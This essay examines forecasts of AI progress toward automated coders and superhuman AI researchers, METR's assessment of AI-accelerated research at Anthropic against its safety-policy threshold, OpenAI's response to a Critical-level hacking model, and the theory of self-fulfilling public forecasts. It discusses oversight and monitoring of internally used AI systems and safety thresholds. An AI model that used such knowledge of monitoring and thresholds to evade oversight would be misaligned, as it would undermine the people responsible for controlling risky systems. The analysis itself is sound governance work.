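They give most weight to coding uplift, the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time in months, then

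months to go = D × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
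| Today's uplift is 4, not 2 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, not 2 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage over the time horizon, but it depends heavily on today's uplift, for which the evidence is poor. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, and METR thinks its results are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

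The full model adds feedback. AI that writes code faster lets a company test more ideas and find better algorithms. Those algorithms produce more capable models, which take over more of the coding. Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends more on research taste, the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results. As AI improves at that too, each experiment produces more progress. An August update slowed this loop slightly by adding the training run to the simulation, because a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new model with it.

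Each of the three forecasters then adjusts the model's estimates. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo barely changes them. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead considers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowers it to 60%.

### How the forecasts moved

The milestones changed between updates, so the dates below are only partly comparable.

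| Published | Whose forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | The model | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | The model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
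| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 |

In February 2026, *AI 2027* was graded by its authors, who found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the story's pace. Observer reports that they expected AGI between 2029 and 2032 at that time. They moved their dates earlier in April and described the further change by August as slight. By August they estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the story's and said they felt somewhat more confident in their forecasts.

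Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI's help alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical rate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, when they reproduced the trajectory of *AI 2027* in their model, it reached that level only around April 2027, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

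Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. The authors looked for wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure, but they reached no firm conclusion and called the analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. Their figures also imply that each point on Epoch's index now speeds up research more than it used to.

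The December 2025 model gave later dates in large part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that assumption was wrong.

The new dates also vary by method.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
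| Extending the research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It is based only on the simulated futures in which the acceleration reached 1.7 by November 2026. Those futures were very unlikely under the model, and the model is least likely to be a good guide to them. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later.

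### Criticisms of the model

The longest-running dispute is about the shape of the time-horizon trend. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months, and all the doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon after 40 months, whatever the horizon was at the start. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this happens after 80 months. It is hard to tell 5% from 10% with a few years of data, so the date depends largely on the forecaster's judgement.

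The blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the original model. A commenter on the critique noted that a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes also matters in the December 2025 version. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the idea of an infinite horizon, arguing that the same curve could become a straight line if difficulty were measured on a scale other than human working time.

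The forecasters accept much of this. In August they called the uncertainty about the curve a huge weakness, and they now give more weight to uplift. But estimates of uplift rely on what employees say about their own productivity. The forecasters reply that a constant bias doesn't affect the growth rate. If staff always report twice the true gain, the gain still doubles on the same schedule. That is correct, but the forecast date also depends on today's level of uplift, and the earlier table shows that the plausible levels lead to dates more than two years apart.

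Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but the same person chose the inputs for each, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that supported their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement also didn't prevent November's surprise, when all three methods' forecasts proved too slow.

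Other critics doubt that the measures track useful work. One, writing in Second Thoughts, pointed out that by the forecasters' own grading, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted, and that the overall score of 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's prediction. Revenue is a good sign that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's later estimate is more direct evidence, and if it is right, the story underestimated uplift, the measure on which it had looked least accurate.

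As well as pointing to slow growth at OpenAI, Naam argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work there and at Google than these forecasts assume. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written earlier in 2026, also found shorter horizons on companies' internal tasks, but only by a factor of two or three, and it found no sign that the gap was growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it put the horizon at about 20 times METR's. Naam has little data from Anthropic, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so neither can settle the question for the whole industry. Naam's evidence gives the most reason to doubt forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher, whose work would include choosing and interpreting experiments, which is hard to check automatically.

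### How much a sound forecast should move

New evidence should change a forecast, so revisions alone don't show that a forecaster is unreliable. But forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise. If they expect next month's evidence to raise their probability, they should raise it now.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and there is a 4% chance that a new report will raise this to 75%. If no such report appears, the forecast should fall to 28%, because 4% × 75% plus 96% × 28% is about 30%. A good forecast can therefore change little for long periods and occasionally jump. Forecasters have a problem when surprises they gave a 4% chance happen much more often than one time in 25, or when the surprises nearly always move the forecast in the same direction, as they did for most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison.

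Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks many of the November revisions fail this test. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate six weeks before METR's report that AI was speeding up its work at least 1.5 times. In his view, anyone who made a large revision after METR's report had made a mistake earlier. The criticism is strongest against people who knew of Anthropic's figure and ignored it. The AI Futures authors could reasonably have discounted a company's claims about itself until outsiders had checked them.

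A sound forecast should also move only a limited amount in total. If the current probability is p, the squared changes in the forecast between now and the outcome should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast of 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, down to 20% and back to 60% has reached 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.41 before the outcome is known. Doing this once could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does it often is overreacting to the news.

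The AI Futures Project's medians aren't enough to apply this test properly, because the group has switched milestones and its medians are dates rather than probabilities. It could fix this by publishing its probability for the same event with every update, such as a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2029. The group has helpfully clarified that none of its dates now allow for government action, whereas some did until August.

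A good revision also identifies which belief was wrong, so that readers know what to change and what to keep. Redwood Research does this when it says it had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as METR's and found them to be about 20 times as long. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does the same for a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She was right that more computing power would drive progress, but her central date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. The November update is incomplete by this standard, because the forecasters moved their dates before they knew why their model had failed. They did publish the miss, along with the probability they had given it, which many forecasters would not have done.

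How far METR's report should move a forecast depends on how likely METR would have been to report such a large acceleration if it weren't happening. Suppose a planner gives a 20% chance to a fast view of AI progress, under which METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a figure. If the chance under the slower view was only 5%, the fast view rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%.

If METR's method is noisy enough that this result had a 20% chance of appearing under the slower view, the probability of the fast view rises only to 38%. Two people who start with the same probability for the fast view and read the same report can therefore end up on opposite sides of 50% if they disagree about how noisy the method is.

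Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He argues that observations of past progress are noisy and that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His caution seems justified, because so much of the November forecast rests on a single report.

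### One decision in August and in November

Suppose a government wants an inspectorate for AI companies to be working before an Automated Coder arrives. Under the cost-loss rule, the inspectorate should be in place by the time the probability that an Automated Coder has arrived reaches 10%. Setting it up takes three years, so the latest start date is three years before a forecaster's probability reaches that level. The last column of the table gives the latest start date for an emergency power to halt a training run, which has the same threshold but takes six months to prepare.

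| August forecast | 10% chance by | Latest start, three-year measure | Latest start, six-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | January 2024 | July 2026 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2024 | July 2026 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | June 2024 | December 2026 |

In August 2026 all three forecasts implied that the government was more than two years late with the inspectorate and should start at once. The November update implied that it was even further behind, which didn't change the decision. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved by about three years, but an official who had waited those months for the forecasters to agree would have gained nothing.

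However, the inspectorate may now open too late to help. Suppose all the harm happens when the Automated Coder arrives, so the inspectorate is useful only if it opens first. The government should then start only if there is more than a 10% chance that the inspectorate opens first and prevents the harm. If the government started in August 2026, the inspectorate would open in August 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast left more than a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after that, Halstead's between 40% and 50%, and Lifland's more than 50%. Assuming the inspectorate would prevent the harm if it opened first, all three forecasts supported starting.

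An inspectorate begun in November would open in November 2029. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to do all the coding, so an Automated Coder would arrive at the same time or earlier. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, the government should still start the inspectorate unless more than three-quarters of the remaining 40% falls before November 2029. If the forecaster gives 80%, it should start unless more than half of the remaining 20% does. If the November forecast were confident enough, the government would therefore reverse its decision and drop the inspectorate because it expected AI to arrive too soon.

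The revision more clearly changes when the government should start preparing the emergency power. Under Lifland's August forecast, it could have waited until December, but under his November forecast it should start immediately. Under Kokotajlo's and Halstead's August forecasts, it should already have started. The power would also give the government some protection during the three years before the inspectorate opens, and if AI progress turns out slower than the November forecast, the inspectorate will still be ready in time.

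## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic had promised to treat a certain speed of AI-assisted research as a warning sign. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led forecasters to move their dates, estimated that research at Anthropic was moving at almost exactly that speed.

Anthropic's promise is in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Like other companies' policies, it contains capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require stated safeguards. The threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns how fast the company improves its own models. If AI doubles the pace of research, abilities that would have taken two years to appear arrive in one, and everyone who has to prepare for them has a year less to do so.

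### The wording and the pledge to pause

The policy defines the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR's reviewers call it an early warning threshold, which fits because a company whose research has doubled in speed still depends on human researchers and can still change course.

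The consequences of crossing the threshold changed on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Tom's Hardware reports, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. The new policy relies on roadmaps of planned safeguards and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how dangerous its models are. Crossing the threshold now calls for a public argument and stronger precautions, but it does not by itself stop training.

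The cost-loss rule shows why a company might want this change. Suppose a pause costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of losses if every company joined in, but only £15 million if Anthropic paused alone (all the sums in this section are invented). The decision threshold is 10% in the first case and 67% in the second. This reasoning doesn't apply to precautions that work whatever rivals do, such as guarding a model against theft. The exception for a company with a significant lead is hard to apply. A company whose research has doubled in speed may be gaining such a lead, but outsiders can't see its unreleased models or those of its rivals.

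### Anthropic's own readings

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed with its argument, but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

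In August, Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less conviction because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026).

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested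 that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the system card, which sets out the model's safety tests, it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of research that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have heeded the card's estimate of at least 1.5 times, but that estimate is consistent with figures both below and above 2.

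### How METR measured the pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys. They did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's released models and other AI tools for the analysis.

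The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could include models the company never released. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9.

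That is METR's estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, while the range from 1.3 to 3 reflects everything METR's staff saw, including evidence they could not publish. Some press accounts merge the two ranges.

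The unreleased models affect the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these newer models, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Including the newer models makes a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders who test only released models, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR's update two weeks later, would have missed much of this evidence.

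METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumes the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

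METR then guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

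The staff polls give a much larger number, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. In these informal Slack votes, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji and without much thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

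There were already reasons to distrust self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them 3 times as fast, yet median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, for an earlier, smaller claim to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them. The author thought this very unlikely.

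METR also cautioned that the true acceleration could be lower, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be higher, because some growth rates had recently risen again and because the index has at times understated real-world effects. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in its latest view.

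### What the public cannot check

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

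Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

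The argument for redaction is plausible for details of training methods, because publishing those could change the pace that METR was trying to measure. It is weaker for summary figures, such as the share of progress that Anthropic attributes to AI in each stage of training. Those figures would be of little use to a rival, but a regulator could learn a good deal from them. Commercial secrecy and public safety are both reasons to make the same redactions here, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a given redaction. Giving a government body confidential access would avoid most of the conflict. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

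METR disclosed two other facts that affect how far readers can rely on its judgement. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

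METR's findings do not seem designed to please Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may welcome the speed that worries a regulator.

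### Four ways to compare the pace with 2

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold had "already been crossed".

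The disagreement is partly about measurement and partly about what Anthropic promised. To separate the two, treat the acceleration as a log-normal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with 1.9 as the median. The logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is

(1.030 − 0.405) ÷ 3.92 = 0.159.

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.051, or 0.32 standard deviations, above that of 1.9. The chance that the total acceleration exceeds 2 is therefore about 37%.

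Anthropic's September finding concerned only the part attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the total's excess over 1, the best estimate of AI's part is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. AI's part exceeds 2 only if the total exceeds 2.25, and the chance of that is about 14%.

Two further readings are possible. Anthropic's August statement compared its current pace with what it would be today without AI. On METR's figures, causes other than AI would alone have raised the pace to 1.18 times its old level, so the ratio is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or 1.61. The policy's phrase instead refers to the pace before AI assistance. METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, when many programmers already used AI. Respondents to METR's May survey thought that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025. If AI was already adding even 10% to the pace during the comparison period, the pace before AI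 was lower than METR's baseline, and the figure attributable to AI rises to 1.89.

| What counts as acceleration | Best estimate | Chance that it exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.90 | 37% |
| AI's part, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.72 | 14% |
| Today's pace, against today's pace without AI | 1.61 | 2% |
| AI's part, if AI already added 10% to the earlier pace | 1.89 | 35% |

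All four rows use the same measurement. Anthropic could deny having crossed the threshold and Cotra could say that it had, without the two disagreeing about any fact in METR's report.

These percentages are approximate. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than a log-normal distribution with that median would, and fitting the distribution to only the upper half of the interval raises the first two chances to 40% and 20%. The guess about AI's share matters more. If AI accounts for 60% of the excess instead of 80%, the 14% falls to 2%. METR's broader judgement has a median of 2 and a 95% chance of a figure between 1.3 and 3. If it is a better guide than the index, the 14% rises to 29%.

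McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy and what new safety and security measures it is taking. A new estimate of the pace would not settle the dispute unless Anthropic also specifies which comparison the threshold uses.

### Acting on an uncertain reading

A company that acts only once its best estimate of the speed-up passes 2 is waiting for a probability of about 50% that the pace has doubled. By the cost-loss rule, that makes sense only if a precaution costs half as much as the loss it would prevent. Suppose stricter security and closer monitoring of AI systems used inside the company cost £50 million and would prevent £250 million of losses if the pace had doubled. The threshold for acting would then be a probability of 20%. At 37%, the expected loss is £92.5 million, which exceeds the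 £50 million cost, so the company should act. At 14%, the expected loss is £35 million, so it should not.

At a threshold of 20%, the choice of definition therefore determines whether the company should act. If the threshold is 10%, it should act on either figure, and if it is 50%, it should act on neither. A catastrophe would cause a loss much larger than £250 million, which lowers the threshold for taking precautions, so Anthropic would have good reason to act even on the 14% figure.

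Measurement error is also a reason to act before the reading reaches the limit. If the true acceleration is exactly 2, half of all unbiased readings will be below 2. With errors as large as those in METR's index, a company that wanted to catch a true doubling 95% of the time would have to act at a reading of about 1.54. This would cause false alarms, since a true acceleration of 1.5 would produce a reading that high about 44% of the time. Those false alarms are worth accepting for a precaution as minor as an outside review, but may not be for a long pause.

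Harm doesn't begin at exactly 2, because an acceleration of 1.97 leaves governments almost exactly as little time as one of 2.03. A company that spends months working out which it has will lose time it needs to prepare. On the second definition in the table, AI's part of the acceleration has to grow from 0.72 to 1 to reach the threshold. That would take less than two and a half months from October if AI's part doubled every five months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed in August for AI's help with coding, and just under six months if it doubled every year. On either assumption, work on a safeguard that takes six months to set up should therefore start now, even if Anthropic is right that it has not yet crossed the threshold.

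Requiring a doubling to be sustained lengthens the delay, though it guards against one unusually strong model making the trend look steeper than it is. If Anthropic waited for six months of evidence at double speed, it would make what used to be a year's progress before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. It would be better to start reversible precautions at the first credible sign of a doubling and keep the longer test for measures that are hard to undo.

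### OpenAI's response to a possible crossing

OpenAI acted on a much weaker finding in August 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes the most dangerous hacking abilities as Critical. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model would reach that level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

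OpenAI acted early, so stricter controls applied for the 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had Critical abilities. If it had waited, people and AI agents inside the company could have kept using Astra under the older rules. OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work on some projects if Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level.

By the same standard, Anthropic would have had to act on its threshold in August, when it said in a private report that it was plausible the pace had more than doubled. The two cases differ in ways that partly justify different treatment. A company can test a model's hacking ability before release, and a single user with access could do serious damage within days. Research acceleration can be seen only in a trend across several models, and the harm comes later, from what those models' successors can do. That delay leaves more time to measure, but a trend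 also takes longer to detect, so the extra time may not help.

"Cannot rule out" would work poorly as a rule for every decision. There are many unlikely dangers that nobody can rule out, and a company that stopped for all of them would either do no research or soon stop taking the rule seriously. The rule worked for OpenAI because the pause was partial and temporary. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the Critical designation and, according to Axios, limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

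### Who should set the threshold

On the Thames, a public agency sets the standard of protection that landowners must build to. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own threshold, supplies the evidence, judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and decides what the public may read about it. Three proposed reforms would each either remove one of these roles from the company or limit its discretion in advance.

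METR measured the pace of research, but applying the cost-loss rule also requires an estimate of how much harm a faster pace would cause. Outside modellers could estimate the chance that a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards against it, and how much a given precaution would reduce that chance. They would have less reason than Anthropic to choose convenient assumptions, but they would need access to the private data. Their estimates might still be imprecise, because expert panels' estimates of AI risk differ by large factors even when experts answer the same question. The modelling would mainly be useful for showing which assumptions most affect the result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, already provides one route to outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the trust could have asked for an external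 review of the August report but had not.

**Tolerances set by a regulator.** A regulator could require a company to treat a threshold as crossed unless the chance that the company has crossed it is below, say, 5%. Anthropic would then have had to act under three of the four definitions above. At present, wide uncertainty helps a company that prefers to carry on, because nobody can show that it has crossed the threshold. Under a 5% tolerance, uncertainty would count against the company, which would give it a reason to show the regulator data that it now withholds. The regulator would have to fix the definition too, or companies would choose the one that gave 2%. It would also need staff who could check the calculation, and AI companies often want to hire the few people who can.

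Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates research, but leaves much of the response undecided until that threshold is reached, when commercial pressure is greatest. A company could instead publish, in advance, a separate threshold for taking each precaution.

| Precaution | Cost (£ million) | Loss prevented if the pace has doubled (£ million) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of the evidence | 2 | 100 | 2% |
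| Stricter security and monitoring | 50 | 250 | 20% |
| Pause in the largest training run | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |

At 14%, only the review would begin, while at 37% the security measures would begin too. Neither figure would justify the pause. Sarma and colleagues object to automatic triggers on the grounds that nobody can specify the right response beforehand. That objection applies mainly to the pause in the last row, because its value depends on what rivals do, so it is a poor reason not to decide the first two responses in advance.

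A stated response gives a company a reason to prefer a low reading, and the more burdensome the response, the stronger the reason. An index like Anthropic's also leaves plenty of room for choice in method, as the range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows, so the company should settle on a method before it sees the data, and someone else should take the measurement. Stated responses are the quickest of the three reforms to adopt because they need no new law, but without an outside measurement they would mostly give Anthropic a stronger reason to find that the pace had not doubled.

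## Election and price forecasts: whether a published prediction can come true

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, unlike METR's measurement of progress that had already happened at Anthropic. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity, and with it the predicted outcome.

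Suppose farmers expect wheat to sell for £180 a tonne next year, but an economist foresees a shortage and a price of £240. If she publishes her forecast, farmers will plant more. Suppose every £1 she adds to the price they expect lowers the actual price by 50p. Publishing £240 adds £60 to their expectations, so wheat sells for £210 and her forecast is £30 too high.

### The replies of 1954

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They then asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance. In the wheat example, she can do so by publishing £220. This raises the price farmers expect by £40, which lowers the actual price by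 £20, from £240 to the £220 she forecast.

Simon considered two ways voters might react to a forecast. In a bandwagon effect they move towards the leading candidate, and in an underdog effect they move towards the one who is behind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers still disagree about how strong the two effects are. A forecast can also hurt the leader without changing anyone's preference, if her supporters think she is safe and stay at home.

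Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability p. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in the true probability. The proof for a single event is short and uses g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the published one.

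- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because no probability exceeds 1.
- A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere on the way. At that value of p, f(p) = p.

The proof fails if the response jumps at a threshold, as when a government closes schools once a forecast passes a set level.

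The proof also doesn't show which number the forecaster should publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that she would need to know exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe her. If farmers only half trust the economist and raise their expectations by half as much, a forecast of £220 leads to a price of £230, whereas a forecast of £228 would have come true. Palacio-Vera finds that a forecaster can manage without this knowledge when people learn from their mistakes and enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. This result is useful for rush-hour traffic, which people face every day, but much less so for an election.

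Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later narrowed the result by showing that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Correcting a forecast until it is right

A forecaster who doesn't know f could try to find the fixed point by trial and error. She publishes a number, estimates the new probability from the response, publishes that, and repeats. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and each point in the published forecast lowers her chance by 0.6 points because some supporters become complacent. Then

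f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

Publishing 80% would lower her chance to 32%. The fixed point is where p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so p = 0.8/1.6, or 50%.

Now suppose that supporters respond much more strongly, so that f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The fixed point is again 50%. The table shows what the forecaster publishes in each round if she replaces her forecast with the latest true probability.

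| Round | Mild response (0.8 − 0.6p) | Strong response (1.25 − 1.5p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 35% |
| 3 | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 54% | 100% |
| 6 | 48% | 0% |
| 7 | 51% | 100% |

With the mild response, each error is 0.6 times the size of the last, so the forecasts settle at 50%. With the strong response, each error is 1.5 times the size of the last, and the forecasts eventually swing between 0% and 100%, even though they started closer to the right answer.

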